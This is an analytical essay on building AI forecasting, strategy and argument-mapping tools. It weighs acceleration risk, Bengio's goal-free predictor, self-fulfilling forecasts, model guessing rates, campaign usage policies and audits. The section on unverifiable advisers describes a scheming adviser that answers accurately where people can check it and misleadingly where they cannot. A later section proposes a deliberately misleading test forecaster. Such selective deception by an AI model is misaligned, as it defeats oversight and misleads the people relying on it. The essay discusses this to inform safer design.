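Gooen suggested testing advisers on how well they predict what experts would conclude after long deliberation, and on strategy games such as Civilization 5. He also proposed recording an adviser's recommendation today and having whichever AI is most trusted in ten years score it. Forecasters could predict that score in the meantime. The score would give strategy something like ground truth, provided the future AI deserved the trust.

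### When nobody can check the adviser

An AI adviser can mislead people without having any goal of its own. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for powerful tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen when training lacks ground truth and rewards users' approval instead, and users may think the tool is getting wiser.

Forethought's example is the moral status of digital minds. If such a tool misled people about this, they might hand the future over to machines that aren't conscious, or mistreat conscious ones. No event would reveal either mistake, whereas a wrong forecast about a housing bill becomes obvious on the day of the vote.

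Having AI systems grade one another doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the first grader scores comforting answers 2 points too high out of 100, and each grader helps train the next. If the bias shrinks by 30% each round, it almost disappears after ten rounds, but if it grows by 30% each round, it reaches about 28 points. Nobody could tell which was happening without an independent check.

Forethought is most worried about conceptual research and sees a similar problem in very long-range forecasts. It is less worried about forecasting in general, because forecasters can build up a record that anyone can check. But a good record on easy questions may lead people to trust the same tool on hard ones. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an editorial in the journal *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest.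 A company whose AI has forecast sales well for three years may then ask it whether to merge with a rival.

If the adviser is also misaligned in the ordinary sense, it could give accurate answers wherever people can check them and misleading ones where they can't. This is why plans to defer to AI require systems that aren't scheming against the people who rely on them.

### A predictor without goals

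Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals. He and his colleagues proposed this design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The AI would generate theories to explain what people have observed, then use them to estimate the probability of an answer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that agency depends on intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want to maximize intelligence while limiting the other two.

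The first of the training's two unusual features is contextualisation, which separates facts from what people say. For example, if a company calls its product safe, the training data record only that the company said so, and the predictor has to judge from all the evidence whether the product is safe (*AI Safety*, 2026). Contextualisation should also keep the predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

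The second condition is consequence invariance, meaning that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Forecasters that train on past events partly meet it, since no forecast can change the past. A system that trains on open questions meets it only if nobody acts on its forecasts before the answers are known. But these forecasters are built on ordinary language models, which may have picked up goals in earlier training.

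#### How safe would it be?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make a mathematical case for the design. They consider harms that would require many coordinated false predictions, and argue that very few possible predictors would make them. Training has no direct reason to favour those few. Their main result is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

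*R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of accuracy before training, and *C* is the factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both are small but doesn't measure them in a working system. It gives requirements for contextualisation but not a finished method.

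The predictor could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. If an agent proposed installing a software update, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm before the update was installed. It would also check its own answers, by comparing the odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if it doesn't answer and 3% if it does. Answering roughly triples the odds, so a system that allows the odds to double at most would withhold the answer.

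The mathematical result doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or agents that developers build around one. An honest predictor would be very useful to an opposition campaign, so the design does little to address the empowerment argument. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and stop the public from asking how agents will behave. Taken literally, the second restriction would rule out most questions about elections and wars.

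#### Forecasts that change the future

The best-known objection is that a prediction can influence what it predicts. Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes the chance that a sound bank will fail. If the forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 98%. A published forecast of either 5% or 98% would therefore be accurate, but the 98% forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.020 versus 0.048, where lower is better). Training that rewarded the accuracy of published forecasts would favour the forecast that causes the bank to fail.

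Under Bengio's design, the predictor answers only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 5%. Separate software then uses explicit rules that people can audit to choose among the forecasts that would be accurate once published, and it could pick the safer one. If no forecast would be accurate, it can choose the one with the smallest error.

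This takes the choice away from the predictor, but someone still has to write the rules. The safer forecast is obvious for a bank, but not for an election in which the forecast affects who turns out to vote. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that how to ensure accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still unsolved. Forethought expects forecasts that change their own outcomes to become a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal, which leaves time to work on it.

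#### Will anyone build it?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that such designs usually depart from the standard way of training leading models, so a company couldn't simply add one to its current system. Customers also want agents. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This makes the design more attractive to companies, but the agent would again combine strategic skill with the power to act, which a pure predictor avoids. In his introduction, Wiblin reports that critics doubt the design would be as sound in practice, and that frontier AI is advancing so fast that the design may arrive too late to matter.

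## If these capabilities are coming anyway, does the objection still matter?

Fast progress in general AI may make Bengio's honest predictor too late to matter, but builders of epistemic AI often cite the same progress in their own defence. If better forecasters and strategists are coming anyway, they argue, one more team can do little harm by building them. People who give this reply may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

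- The capability is inevitable. To show this, a team can point to other groups with similar results. It also needs an estimate of when they would finish, since "sooner or later" could mean next month or in five years.
- This project's contribution is tiny. The team needs an estimate of how much faster the whole field moves because of the project, including anything that other developers copy from it.
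- Someone less careful would do the work instead. The team should be able to name a likely rival and explain why the rival's version would be worse. It also needs evidence that its own tool would replace the rival's, rather than leave the world with both.

A team can't easily claim both that it is too small to speed up AI and that its work will prevent something worse, because a team that small is usually also too small to keep a careless rival out of the market.

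Chatbots are a real case of a careful developer holding back. Christiano pointed out that Anthropic had trained an assistant very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out, and had deliberately used it for research without drawing attention to it. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's restraint lasted only until a rival was ready. This supports the claim that somebody else will act, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have gone first. Releasing its assistant might just have started the race between Google and Microsoft earlier.

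### Weighing the benefit against the harm

In their appendices for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt compare the benefit of having a tool earlier with the cost of advanced AI arriving earlier. As an inequality, a project is worth doing if

*b* × *t* > *h* × *a*

where *t* is how much earlier the tool arrives because of the project, *b* is the benefit of each month gained, *a* is how much earlier advanced AI arrives because of the project, and *h* is the harm from each day lost. Even a tool that has little to do with AI research can affect *a*. It can add to the excitement about AI and attract investment, which speeds AI up, or draw talented people away from other AI work, which slows it down.

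If the capabilities are coming anyway, both *t* and *a* are smaller. If others would have built the tool next year, the project adds at most a year of benefits. The table uses invented numbers for a project that would do more harm than good if nobody else were working on anything similar. Each month of having the tool earlier adds 3 points, and each day by which advanced AI arrives earlier subtracts 4.

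| Situation | Tool arrives earlier by | Benefit | Advanced AI arrives earlier by | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is working on it | 12 months | 36 | 15 days | 60 | −24 |
| Others would soon do all of the same work | 4 months | 12 | 5 days | 20 | −8 |
| Others are mainly working on the skills that AI research needs | 4 months | 12 | 2 days | 8 | +4 |
| A new general model overtakes the tool, but AI companies keep using its training method | 1 month | 3 | 5 days | 20 | −17 |

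In the second row, competition cuts both the benefit and the harm by two thirds. The project does less damage, but it still isn't worth doing. The reply justifies the project only in the third row, where competition reduces the harm more than the benefit. In the last row, general progress has removed most of the benefit but left the harm, so "it's coming anyway" is a reason to stop.

The result also depends on *h*, how bad someone thinks faster AI would be, and people disagree widely about that. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that some tools will probably still be worth building whatever view one takes. They also expect the loss from going without such tools to grow as AI applications have more influence on what matters in the world.

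### When a short lead is enough

Forethought describes several ways swamping can happen. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity pays for a tool, companies may stop working on something similar, so that a year or two later the tool is no better than it would have been without the charity. Automation may also let anyone repeat the work later at almost no cost. Or the underlying technology may change, as when deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete.

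A temporary lead can still be valuable if it comes at the right time. Suppose a team releases a forecaster in January that is nine months ahead of ordinary models, and a parliament votes on an AI law in June. The legislators get better forecasts than they otherwise would have. If the vote is in December, ordinary models will have caught up, and the team will have contributed nothing to that decision. A lead can also matter if it helps its owner make further improvements, although that help won't last forever.

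Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing work that companies have little reason to pay for, or that depends on human input and so is slow to automate. They also expect a good dataset to outlast a scaffold written for one model. This advice is sensible, but it makes the objection harder to weigh, because a dataset that stays useful for years may also help AI companies for longer than a scaffold that the next model makes unnecessary, unless they have little use for the dataset's subject.

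### Do small contributions add up?

The AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* in 2023, partly to answer Christiano's defence of feedback training. The essay argues that AI progress compounds, so a small push now could hasten a dangerous system much more than it appears to.

A commenter objected that compounding adds nothing, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that AI's capability, on some scale, doubles every year and becomes dangerous in four years, at 16 times today's level. A project that achieves a month's worth of progress overnight raises capability by about 6%. The absolute size of that gain grows each year, but AI still becomes dangerous only one month early. The same is true in any model where the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is. The one-month lead grows if the project also changes something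 else, such as by increasing investment, as Habryka thought ChatGPT had done, and shrinks if developers then have to wait for chips.

The essay's better point is that small accelerations add up. If fifty teams each bring powerful AI forward by a week, and each dismisses its own week as negligible, together they bring it forward by almost a year. Their benefits add up as well, but if a team counts benefits across the whole movement, it should count harm the same way.

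Christiano had also argued, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that much of any delay would be lost later. If researchers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer, and progress will be more abrupt once they notice. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replies that finding a model's hidden abilities itself speeds up AI. Its example is step-by-step prompting, which a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it spread and led to reasoning models.

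Another commenter suggested a strict test for this sort of work. Revealing a hidden ability is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly have revealed it anyway, and nobody invests or learns more because it was revealed early. A public demonstration of an AI that is excellent at strategy would probably fail this test, since investors and governments would notice.

#### The 1% estimate

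In an exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano roughly estimated the effect of safety research on AI timelines. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about speeding up AI, he expected them to speed it up by less than 1%. If powerful AI would otherwise take ten years, 1% is about five weeks. This estimate covers all safety researchers together, so it partly addresses the worry about fifty teams that each ignore the week by which they speed up AI.

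He based this estimate on general reasoning rather than data. He thought that adding 10% more people to capabilities research would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed up capabilities. For the speedup to stay below 1%, each would have to contribute less than about a third as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does.

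That assumption is weaker for epistemic AI, because people who train forecasters are trying to make models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Woodside counted accuracy as a capability. If these people contributed as much to capabilities as capabilities researchers do, the figure would be 3%, or about 16 weeks in ten years. But that figure assumes they make up 10% of AI researchers, and epistemic AI employs far fewer.

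An average can also hide one very influential project. By Habryka's numbers, feedback training alone brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks, about as much as Christiano's estimate allows for all safety research over a decade. In the exchange with Hendrycks, another commenter similarly objected that people who worry about AI safety have unusually many of the field's best ideas. Christiano answered that the field already overrates clever ideas compared with spending more on larger models. He thought that safety-minded people had deliberately sped AI up, mainly by helping OpenAI train GPT-3. If he is right, the main danger is from people who set out to advance capabilities for the sake of safety, which describes some plans for epistemic AI quite well.

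#### Research that can't be hurried

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to defending any project on the grounds that it helps safety more than capabilities, because adding researchers doesn't speed up some kinds of safety work. In his example, four problems each take 25 years, however many people work on them, and powerful AI is 26 years away. A project that brings AI forward by two years is then fatal, even if it completes all the other safety research.

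Soares expects that many people can easily divide up the work of studying existing models' behaviour, but not the work of finding the right concepts. He compares the search for concepts to Einstein's work on general relativity, and says some fields have had to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with the problem. Safety research may not need any step that long, and nobody knows how much of it has to be done one step after another.

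Christiano's estimate and Soares's argument are easier to compare if both are expressed in time. In the example, 1% of 26 years is about three months, and the slow research has a year to spare. But nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any point in a 20-year period, and the slow research will finish somewhere in the middle of it. Bringing AI forward by five weeks then lowers the chance that the research finishes in time by about half a percentage point. Someone who thinks that missing the deadline could mean extinction will consider that a lot of added risk to accept for a better forecaster, but a tool that lowered the risk by two percentage points would still be worth it.

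Soares also argues that mainstream research is more likely than unusual research to speed up AI, but only slightly accelerates it when it does, because somebody else would have had the same idea a few months or years later. Unusual research will probably have no effect, but if it does speed up AI, it may do so by a lot. "It's coming anyway" is therefore a better defence for building another news forecaster than for developing a new way to train models on questions without answers.

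Some of the protection that epistemic AI is supposed to provide may take a long time to develop. *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Judging by similar fields, Dai thinks this could take several decades at least. He worries that a movement to build the defences sooner would attract people whose careers and status depended on having good solutions. They might overrate their solutions and make it harder to agree on a pause. Some defences, such as flagging a false claim in an advertisement, surely don't need decades of philosophy, but deciding when someone has been persuaded legitimately might.

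### Can the work be easy and have no side effects?

The LessWrong critic who called these projects a bad bet noticed that their supporters sometimes make conflicting arguments. They ask for money on the grounds that better judgement is easy to improve and AI companies have ignored it, but when asked about speeding up AI, they answer that companies have spent billions and already found all the easy improvements. The critic found it hard to believe all three claims at once: that the work is tractable, that it overlaps with AI capabilities, and that no easy gains in capabilities are left.

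The best answer is that the skills that are easy to improve can differ from the skills that AI research also needs. Suppose a team teaches a model to judge whether a proposed treaty will hold. Few people have worked on how treaties fail, so a few hundred good examples might help a lot. The task also requires logical reasoning, as does AI research, but companies already spend so much on improving that skill that the same examples will hardly improve it further. The researcher who worked on the decision-theory dataset said that a better prompt alone often improves a model a lot at fairly narrow philosophical tasks.

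A team can check whether this is true of its own project by testing the model on new treaties, programming and experimental design, both before and after training. If only the treaty score goes up, the answer holds for that model. If the other scores also go up, the shared skills had room for improvement, and the team has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

The critic also pointed out that open-weight models may be easier to advance than the leading ones, and that doing so could also be dangerous. A method that adds nothing at a company with a billion-dollar training budget might still improve a model that anyone can download. This is a realistic possibility, because several of the forecasting experiments trained open-weight models.

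### Are they really coming anyway?

AI forecasting fits the premise well, since it has improved mainly because general models have improved. The premise might also seem to fit the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which Gooen founded in 2019 and which stopped developing new software and doing new research in 2026. Its best-known tools, Guesstimate and Squiggle, let people write an estimate as a range instead of a single number and calculate with it.

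Gooen wrote that he had felt constrained by his computing budget and had become more concerned that powerful AI might come soon. Google DeepMind had offered him a position in AI safety, and he decided the job would do more good. He mentioned language models only when someone asked why he hadn't turned the tools into a business. One of several reasons he gave was that more powerful models were changing the trade-offs around decision tools, but he didn't say they had made his work pointless.

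Money seems to have been at least as much of a problem as swamping. Gooen said that two funding programmes interested in this kind of work had closed fairly quickly, and that the institute had mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year. By comparison, OpenAI's median researcher uses about $600,000 worth of AI, at list prices, in 250 working days. General models may well replace Squiggle, but the institute's closure is better evidence that few people will pay for tools aimed at researchers and charities. So even if a capability is coming anyway, there may be nobody paying to apply it to a particular use.

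#### Models that guess

Knowing when not to answer is an important part of epistemic AI, and it hasn't improved reliably with general capability. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The testing firm calls this the hallucination rate:

Guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

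Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall result. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, for a net score of 67 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It declines or only partly answers the other 9%, so its guessing rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

| Model | General ability | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | First on the firm's Intelligence Index | About 57% |
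| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | Slightly behind Astra at its highest setting | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | A very small model | 8% |

The rankings come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The two most capable models guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly, while a model small enough to run on a phone guesses on very few. A low guessing rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. But Gemini 4 Carbon is almost as capable as the leaders and rarely guesses, so developers don't have to choose between capability and a low guessing rate.

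The rate hasn't fallen steadily over time either. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than any other model but guessed on 86% of the rest, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without reducing accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher, at 59%, but Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in the meantime, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

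These differences probably come from what each developer chose to reward. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that most benchmarks reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence in training. Google's results show that a large company can fix the problem without help from an epistemic AI project, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's show that competition doesn't force a company to fix it by any particular date. A project that got them to do so a year earlier could do a lot of good and would be unlikely to speed up AI research much, because learning to admit ignorance more often doesn't teach a model any new facts.

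The guessing rate measures whether a model declines to answer factual questions, but not whether its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. A model can evidently be good at estimating the chance of an election result and still make up the date of the last election. The highest-ranked bot developers who answered Metaculus's survey about its spring tournament all used OpenAI models, and in the same season GPT-5.5 was guessing on 86% of the facts it didn't know.

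## Which design and release choices keep these tools defensive?

Google got a low guessing rate without giving up much capability, so some of a tool's harms depend on its builders' choices, starting with what to build.

### Build what AI laboratories can't reuse

AI laboratories can reuse a new training technique much more easily than a set of test questions about treaties or a better way to display an argument. A builder worried about acceleration should therefore prefer evaluations, datasets and interfaces.

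In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden favours evaluations because they can stay useful for years and show everyone when models become good at a task. But he also thinks that measuring an ability helps advance it, because a good benchmark inspires developers to beat it. So the builder should choose carefully what the benchmark rewards. In one test he proposes, a team makes an AI forecaster as subtly misleading as it can, and researchers see whether people who take its advice notice that they are being misled. Developers who competed on that test would have to make their users harder to fool. The misleading forecaster would be a dangerous product, so the researchers shouldn't release it.

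Good datasets are slow to make. Forethought suggests collecting people's judgements of what wise decisions look like, or recording researchers' discussions, and starting now because extra AI labour may not speed this up much. Interfaces are quicker to build and to copy, but a campaign can use the same interface to present a one-sided selection of arguments.

### A predictor that knows only the weather

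Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts storms very well and does almost nothing else. It takes two recent snapshots of the global atmosphere and predicts the next one, six hours ahead, along with each storm's position, strength and size. It then uses its own predictions to make the next one, for up to 15 days. Random numbers make each run slightly different, and this year forecasters get 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

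Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe the training method behind it. Training minimises a score that, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts:

Score = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between the forecasts

Suppose a storm's winds are equally likely to reach 150 or 250 km/h. A forecast that gives each speed a 50% chance scores 50 − 25 = 25, whichever happens. A forecast of 150 for certain scores 0 or 100, which averages 50, and a forecast of 200 for certain always scores 50. Lower scores are better, so the model does best on average by reporting its uncertainty.

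*WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, a gain that would usually take about a decade. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reports that, up to early September, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths beat the US National Hurricane Center's by as much as 30%. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models predicted that it would head towards Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) credits the DeepMind model with pointing from the start to the Florida Panhandle, where the storm landed.

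*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) gives a full list of its model's inputs and outputs, which is the best evidence that the model is narrow. They are quantities such as temperature, wind, humidity and pressure, plus the time and a map of land and sea. The model takes in no text, so it can't answer a campaign's questions about voters or a laboratory's questions about training runs. Its methods could still spread, especially since Google DeepMind has released the code and weights, but there is little sign so far that they have made general models more capable.

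Few subjects have the data this approach requires. The model learned from decades of global measurements and nearly 5,000 past storms, and nobody has a comparable record of treaties. Builders could try the approach for crop yields or electricity demand, but answering a question about a coup requires a system that can read the news.

Even an excellent narrow model may need people to interpret it. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the DeepMind model had the lowest average error, but its predicted track jumped from one run to the next. The Hurricane Center moved its forecast steadily east. It gives up some accuracy for this consistency because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours.

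Keeping a tool narrow mainly answers the acceleration argument, since a narrow tool can still be misused. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and could help people design either medicines or harmful biological agents. A model that predicted only which voters would stay home if discouraged would also be narrow, and it could be used to suppress votes.

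### How the tool should behave

Tools for policy and argument usually need a general language model, so their builders have to limit harm through the tool's behaviour. Cited sources let users check a claim, and calibrated probabilities help them judge how much to rely on it. Both protect users from a bad tool, but they don't stop a campaign or a hedge fund from using a good one. A tool that cites only accurate sources can still mislead by what it omits, as the campaign about the town's water did.

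An AI tool is harder to use for telling each group what it wants to hear if it gives every audience the same answer. Finnveden suggested laws against AI systems that systematically make contradictory statements to different audiences, and against paying developers to make their systems favour the payer. Independent evaluators could test for both. For example, they might ask whether rent control reduces building, first as a tenant and then as a landlord. A tool that answers no to the tenant and yes to the landlord would fail. But a tool could give the tenant three studies of lower rents and the landlord three studies of lost construction without contradicting itself, so evaluators should also compare which points come first in each answer.

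One drawback of this rule is that some answers should differ between users. A tenant in Berlin and one in Boston, for example, need different legal advice. The rule is also easy to evade if it applies to each copy of a tool separately, because a campaign can run one copy for tenants and another for landlords, each consistent with itself. The rule therefore has to apply to the operator, across all the copies it runs.

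Builders should also avoid training or ranking anything by how much it changes people's minds. In Hackenburg's experiments, ranking replies this way made open models more persuasive but slightly less accurate. A builder who never records which replies changed opinions also can't sell or leak that data, though a determined customer can still collect it by surveying its own users. Builders would lose an obvious measure of success, because a tool that helps people think should sometimes change their minds. Finnveden suggests testing instead whether people answer factual questions on a subject better or worse after talking to the AI about related matters.

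### What AI developers let campaigns do

Many small builders rent a model, so the model developer's rules on persuasion also apply to their tools. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* ban campaign messages produced at scale, even if they are true and a person reviews each one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* focuses on deception. Its current version took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies.

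| What a campaign wants to do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise polls and research for its staff | Allowed | Not banned |
| Write truthful advertisements for 40 groups of voters | Banned | Not banned, unless it hides the sponsor |
| Choose which voter gets which message | Banned | No specific rule |
| Run a chatbot that talks to voters | Banned | Not banned, but must disclose that it is AI |
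| Invent endorsements or supporters | Banned | Banned |

Anthropic used to have stricter rules on political content. In June 2024 it banned promoting any candidate, party or political position. In 2025 it replaced this with bans on deception and voter targeting. The current policy has no specific clause on targeting, although its privacy and surveillance rules might cover some ways of collecting the data used for it. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the Grok models, starts from the aim of giving users as much control as is lawful, responsible and safe.

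Dropping the targeting clause may matter less than it seems, since personalisation added little to persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments. The difference over chatbots is more important, because conversations full of factual claims moved people most. OpenAI's rule is also easier to enforce, because a company can more easily detect that a customer is producing thousands of messages than judge whether those messages mislead. But the rule also prevents a candidate with little money from using the model to write honest leaflets, while a rich opponent can pay people to write them.

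Both companies' rules allow the planning that a mapper helps with most. A campaign can use either company's models to find the most common objections to its position, then have its staff write the leaflet. It can also switch to an open-weight model, with no supplier monitoring its use.

Models don't always follow their developers' written rules. Anthropic bans misleading content about events, but Claude Opus 4.6 usually agreed when researchers asked it to argue for conspiracy theories. *SpecEval* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's rules, and a lower score for avoiding political manipulation.

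In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that lists the severe risks it tracks. An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion was hard to test before release and that terms of service could reasonably deal with it. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake. Later experiments showed that researchers can measure persuasion quite precisely, though they need thousands of participants, so difficulty is now a weaker reason not to test for it.

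### Who gets the tool, and when

A builder can release a tool to everyone at once, start with a few institutions, or keep it private. Corsi and colleagues point out that restricting access limits misuse but slows defensive uses. They think attackers often have the advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less planning than protecting against all of them. Publishing a model's weights is the most open kind of release, since anyone can then modify the model and nobody can recall it. A builder who runs the tool as an online service can still withdraw it.

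Finnveden generally wanted wide access. For very powerful tools, he thought it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get access at about the same time, so that each could check what the others did with them. This addresses the fear that a government will get the tools first and entrench itself. It would also remove the temporary lead that tempted country A to attack country B.

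The objection is that every new user might misuse the tool. Suppose a strategic planner carries the following risks, in percentage points, with all figures invented:

| Who has it | Abuse that nobody can check | Misuse by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The government, the opposition and three watchdogs | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Everyone | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Staged access is best here because the first few rivals provide most of the checking, while the danger of misuse keeps growing with the number of users. If other users could do only a quarter as much harm, the totals would be 6, 2.25 and 2, and the builder should release the tool to everyone. Finnveden's case for rival access is therefore strongest for tools too dangerous to publish. For an ordinary forecasting tool, it is simpler to give everyone access.

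Anthropic already lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, which shows that a company can run staged access. But the builder has to decide which parties and watchdogs qualify, which gives it a great deal of power. In a country without a legal opposition, the government may be the only applicant. Even where there is an opposition, staged access can favour the government. Anthropic's policy also allows contracts that tailor the restrictions for certain government customers. If the opposition had to follow the standard rules, the government would have a looser version of the same tool.

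Institutions with early access can also pass answers to their friends, and a watchdog with the same formal access as a ministry still has a smaller computing budget. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but much depends on how long the company's staff have a better model than its customers do.

### Who checks the tool

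Wide access can create another danger, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption builds more trust. This is usually harmless, but it can entrench a tool that doesn't deserve the trust. Someone might build an apparently neutral adviser to manipulate people. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool will arrive early and, for commercial reasons, recommend itself over its rivals.

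Independent tests of an epistemic AI tool help much more when users can easily leave it. Suppose a tool has most of the market, and each year a tenth of its users ask it whether they should switch. If it always recommends itself and they believe it, nobody leaves. If published test results persuade half of them to leave, its user base shrinks by 5% a year and takes more than 13 years to halve. If users can also take their saved work with them, so that 40% consider switching each year and half of those leave, the user base halves in about three years.

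Forethought recommends open infrastructure that outsiders can audit, with records that people could use to settle disputes over which tool is trustworthy. Auditors would want all of a forecaster's past forecasts, including the bad ones. For a mapper, they would want the sources it considered, the instructions it followed and the reason it ranked each point where it did. Finnveden proposes that institutions with different political affiliations verify a tool, or train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether the answers converge. Convergence would make it less likely that the answers reflect one developer's hidden bias, although systems trained on the same text could share a mistake.

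Audits cost money, and openness helps people who want to cheat. If a campaign knows how a mapper ranks evidence, it can set up several apparently independent websites that support its claim. Anthropic's policy bans using Claude to plant sources this way, but people can use other tools. Auditors therefore have to check where the sources come from, as well as the code.

Forethought also wants builders whose incentives match the public good, but admits that such builders seldom have much money. As a compromise, it suggests that poorer organisations publish evaluations and leave richer ones to build the tools. It disagrees that careful builders should wait, because some tool will get the advantage of being first, and the result might be worse if only careless builders competed for that advantage. This is a good reply only if outsiders can confirm that the careful builder's tool is better, since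 otherwise any builder could make the same argument.

### What to publish, and when to stop

The LessWrong critic who called these projects a bad bet wanted builders to invite extensive outside criticism, in public unless the idea itself is dangerous. The critic also wanted them to commit in advance to a policy for hazardous findings. Committing in advance matters because a team that has just discovered something impressive has a strong reason to decide that it is safe.

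Such a policy could set a limit on how much a training method may raise the model's scores in programming and experimental design. If either score rises past the limit, the team would publish the evaluation but withhold the method until two outside reviewers agree to release it. The reviewers should see everything, because secrecy makes errors harder to find. Withholding the method may also fail to keep it secret, since the critic warned that even vague details can be enough for others to reproduce a technique.

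Gooen hoped that well-meant projects could limit their own harm if builders used their tools to estimate the value of further work and stopped when the estimate turned negative. This is sensible, and the estimates should improve as the tools do. But they require forecasting the distant effects of one project, the kind of question AI forecasters have the least practice with. Builders may also ignore an unwelcome estimate, and stopping can't undo what they published while their tool was still poor.

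The rule works least well against projects whose own tools mislead people. Suppose 30 of 100 projects do more harm than good, 20 because they speed up AI and 10 because their tools mislead people. If the tools detect 80% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, the rule stops 16 of the 20 and 1 of the 10. A tool that has learned to please its users may well rate its builders' work as valuable. The main comparison in *SpecEval* has a similar weakness, because it uses a developer's own model to judge how well that model follows the developer's rules.

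Builders can improve the rule by consulting a rival's forecaster and some sceptics as well as their own tool. They can also ask narrower questions, such as how much a training run will raise a model's programming score, or what share of customers will be political campaigns a year from now. The answers arrive soon enough to show whose forecasts deserve attention. The team should choose its stopping point before it sees any forecasts, and let someone outside the team announce whether it has been reached.

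### A decision about one argument mapper

Suppose a nonprofit with four employees wants to build a mapper for a city's debate over a rent law. It pays to use an existing model, so it hardly affects AI research. Its main contribution is a set of 300 housing arguments that lawyers, tenants and landlords have checked. It could train a model to judge arguments better but decides not to, because the method might be useful to AI laboratories and the next general model may be good enough anyway.

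Everyone sees the same map, which lists the points that matter most to a fair assessment first and gives a source for each. The nonprofit asks the tenants' association and the landlords' federation to agree on the ranking rules before either has seen a map. Finnveden noted that people may be more willing to support a truth-seeking method while they still expect it to prove them right. Each side then appoints an auditor.

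The property company offers $200,000 for a feature that predicts which argument would change each resident's mind, and the nonprofit refuses. A resident can still ask what would change her own mind, but that part of the tool runs on her computer and sends nothing back.

Before release, the nonprofit pays for a trial to test whether the map helps people resist a misleading chatbot without making them resist an accurate one. It decides beforehand to release the mapper only if the map reduces the misleading chatbot's influence by at least three points more than it reduces the accurate one's. If the map falls short, the nonprofit publishes the result but not the mapper.

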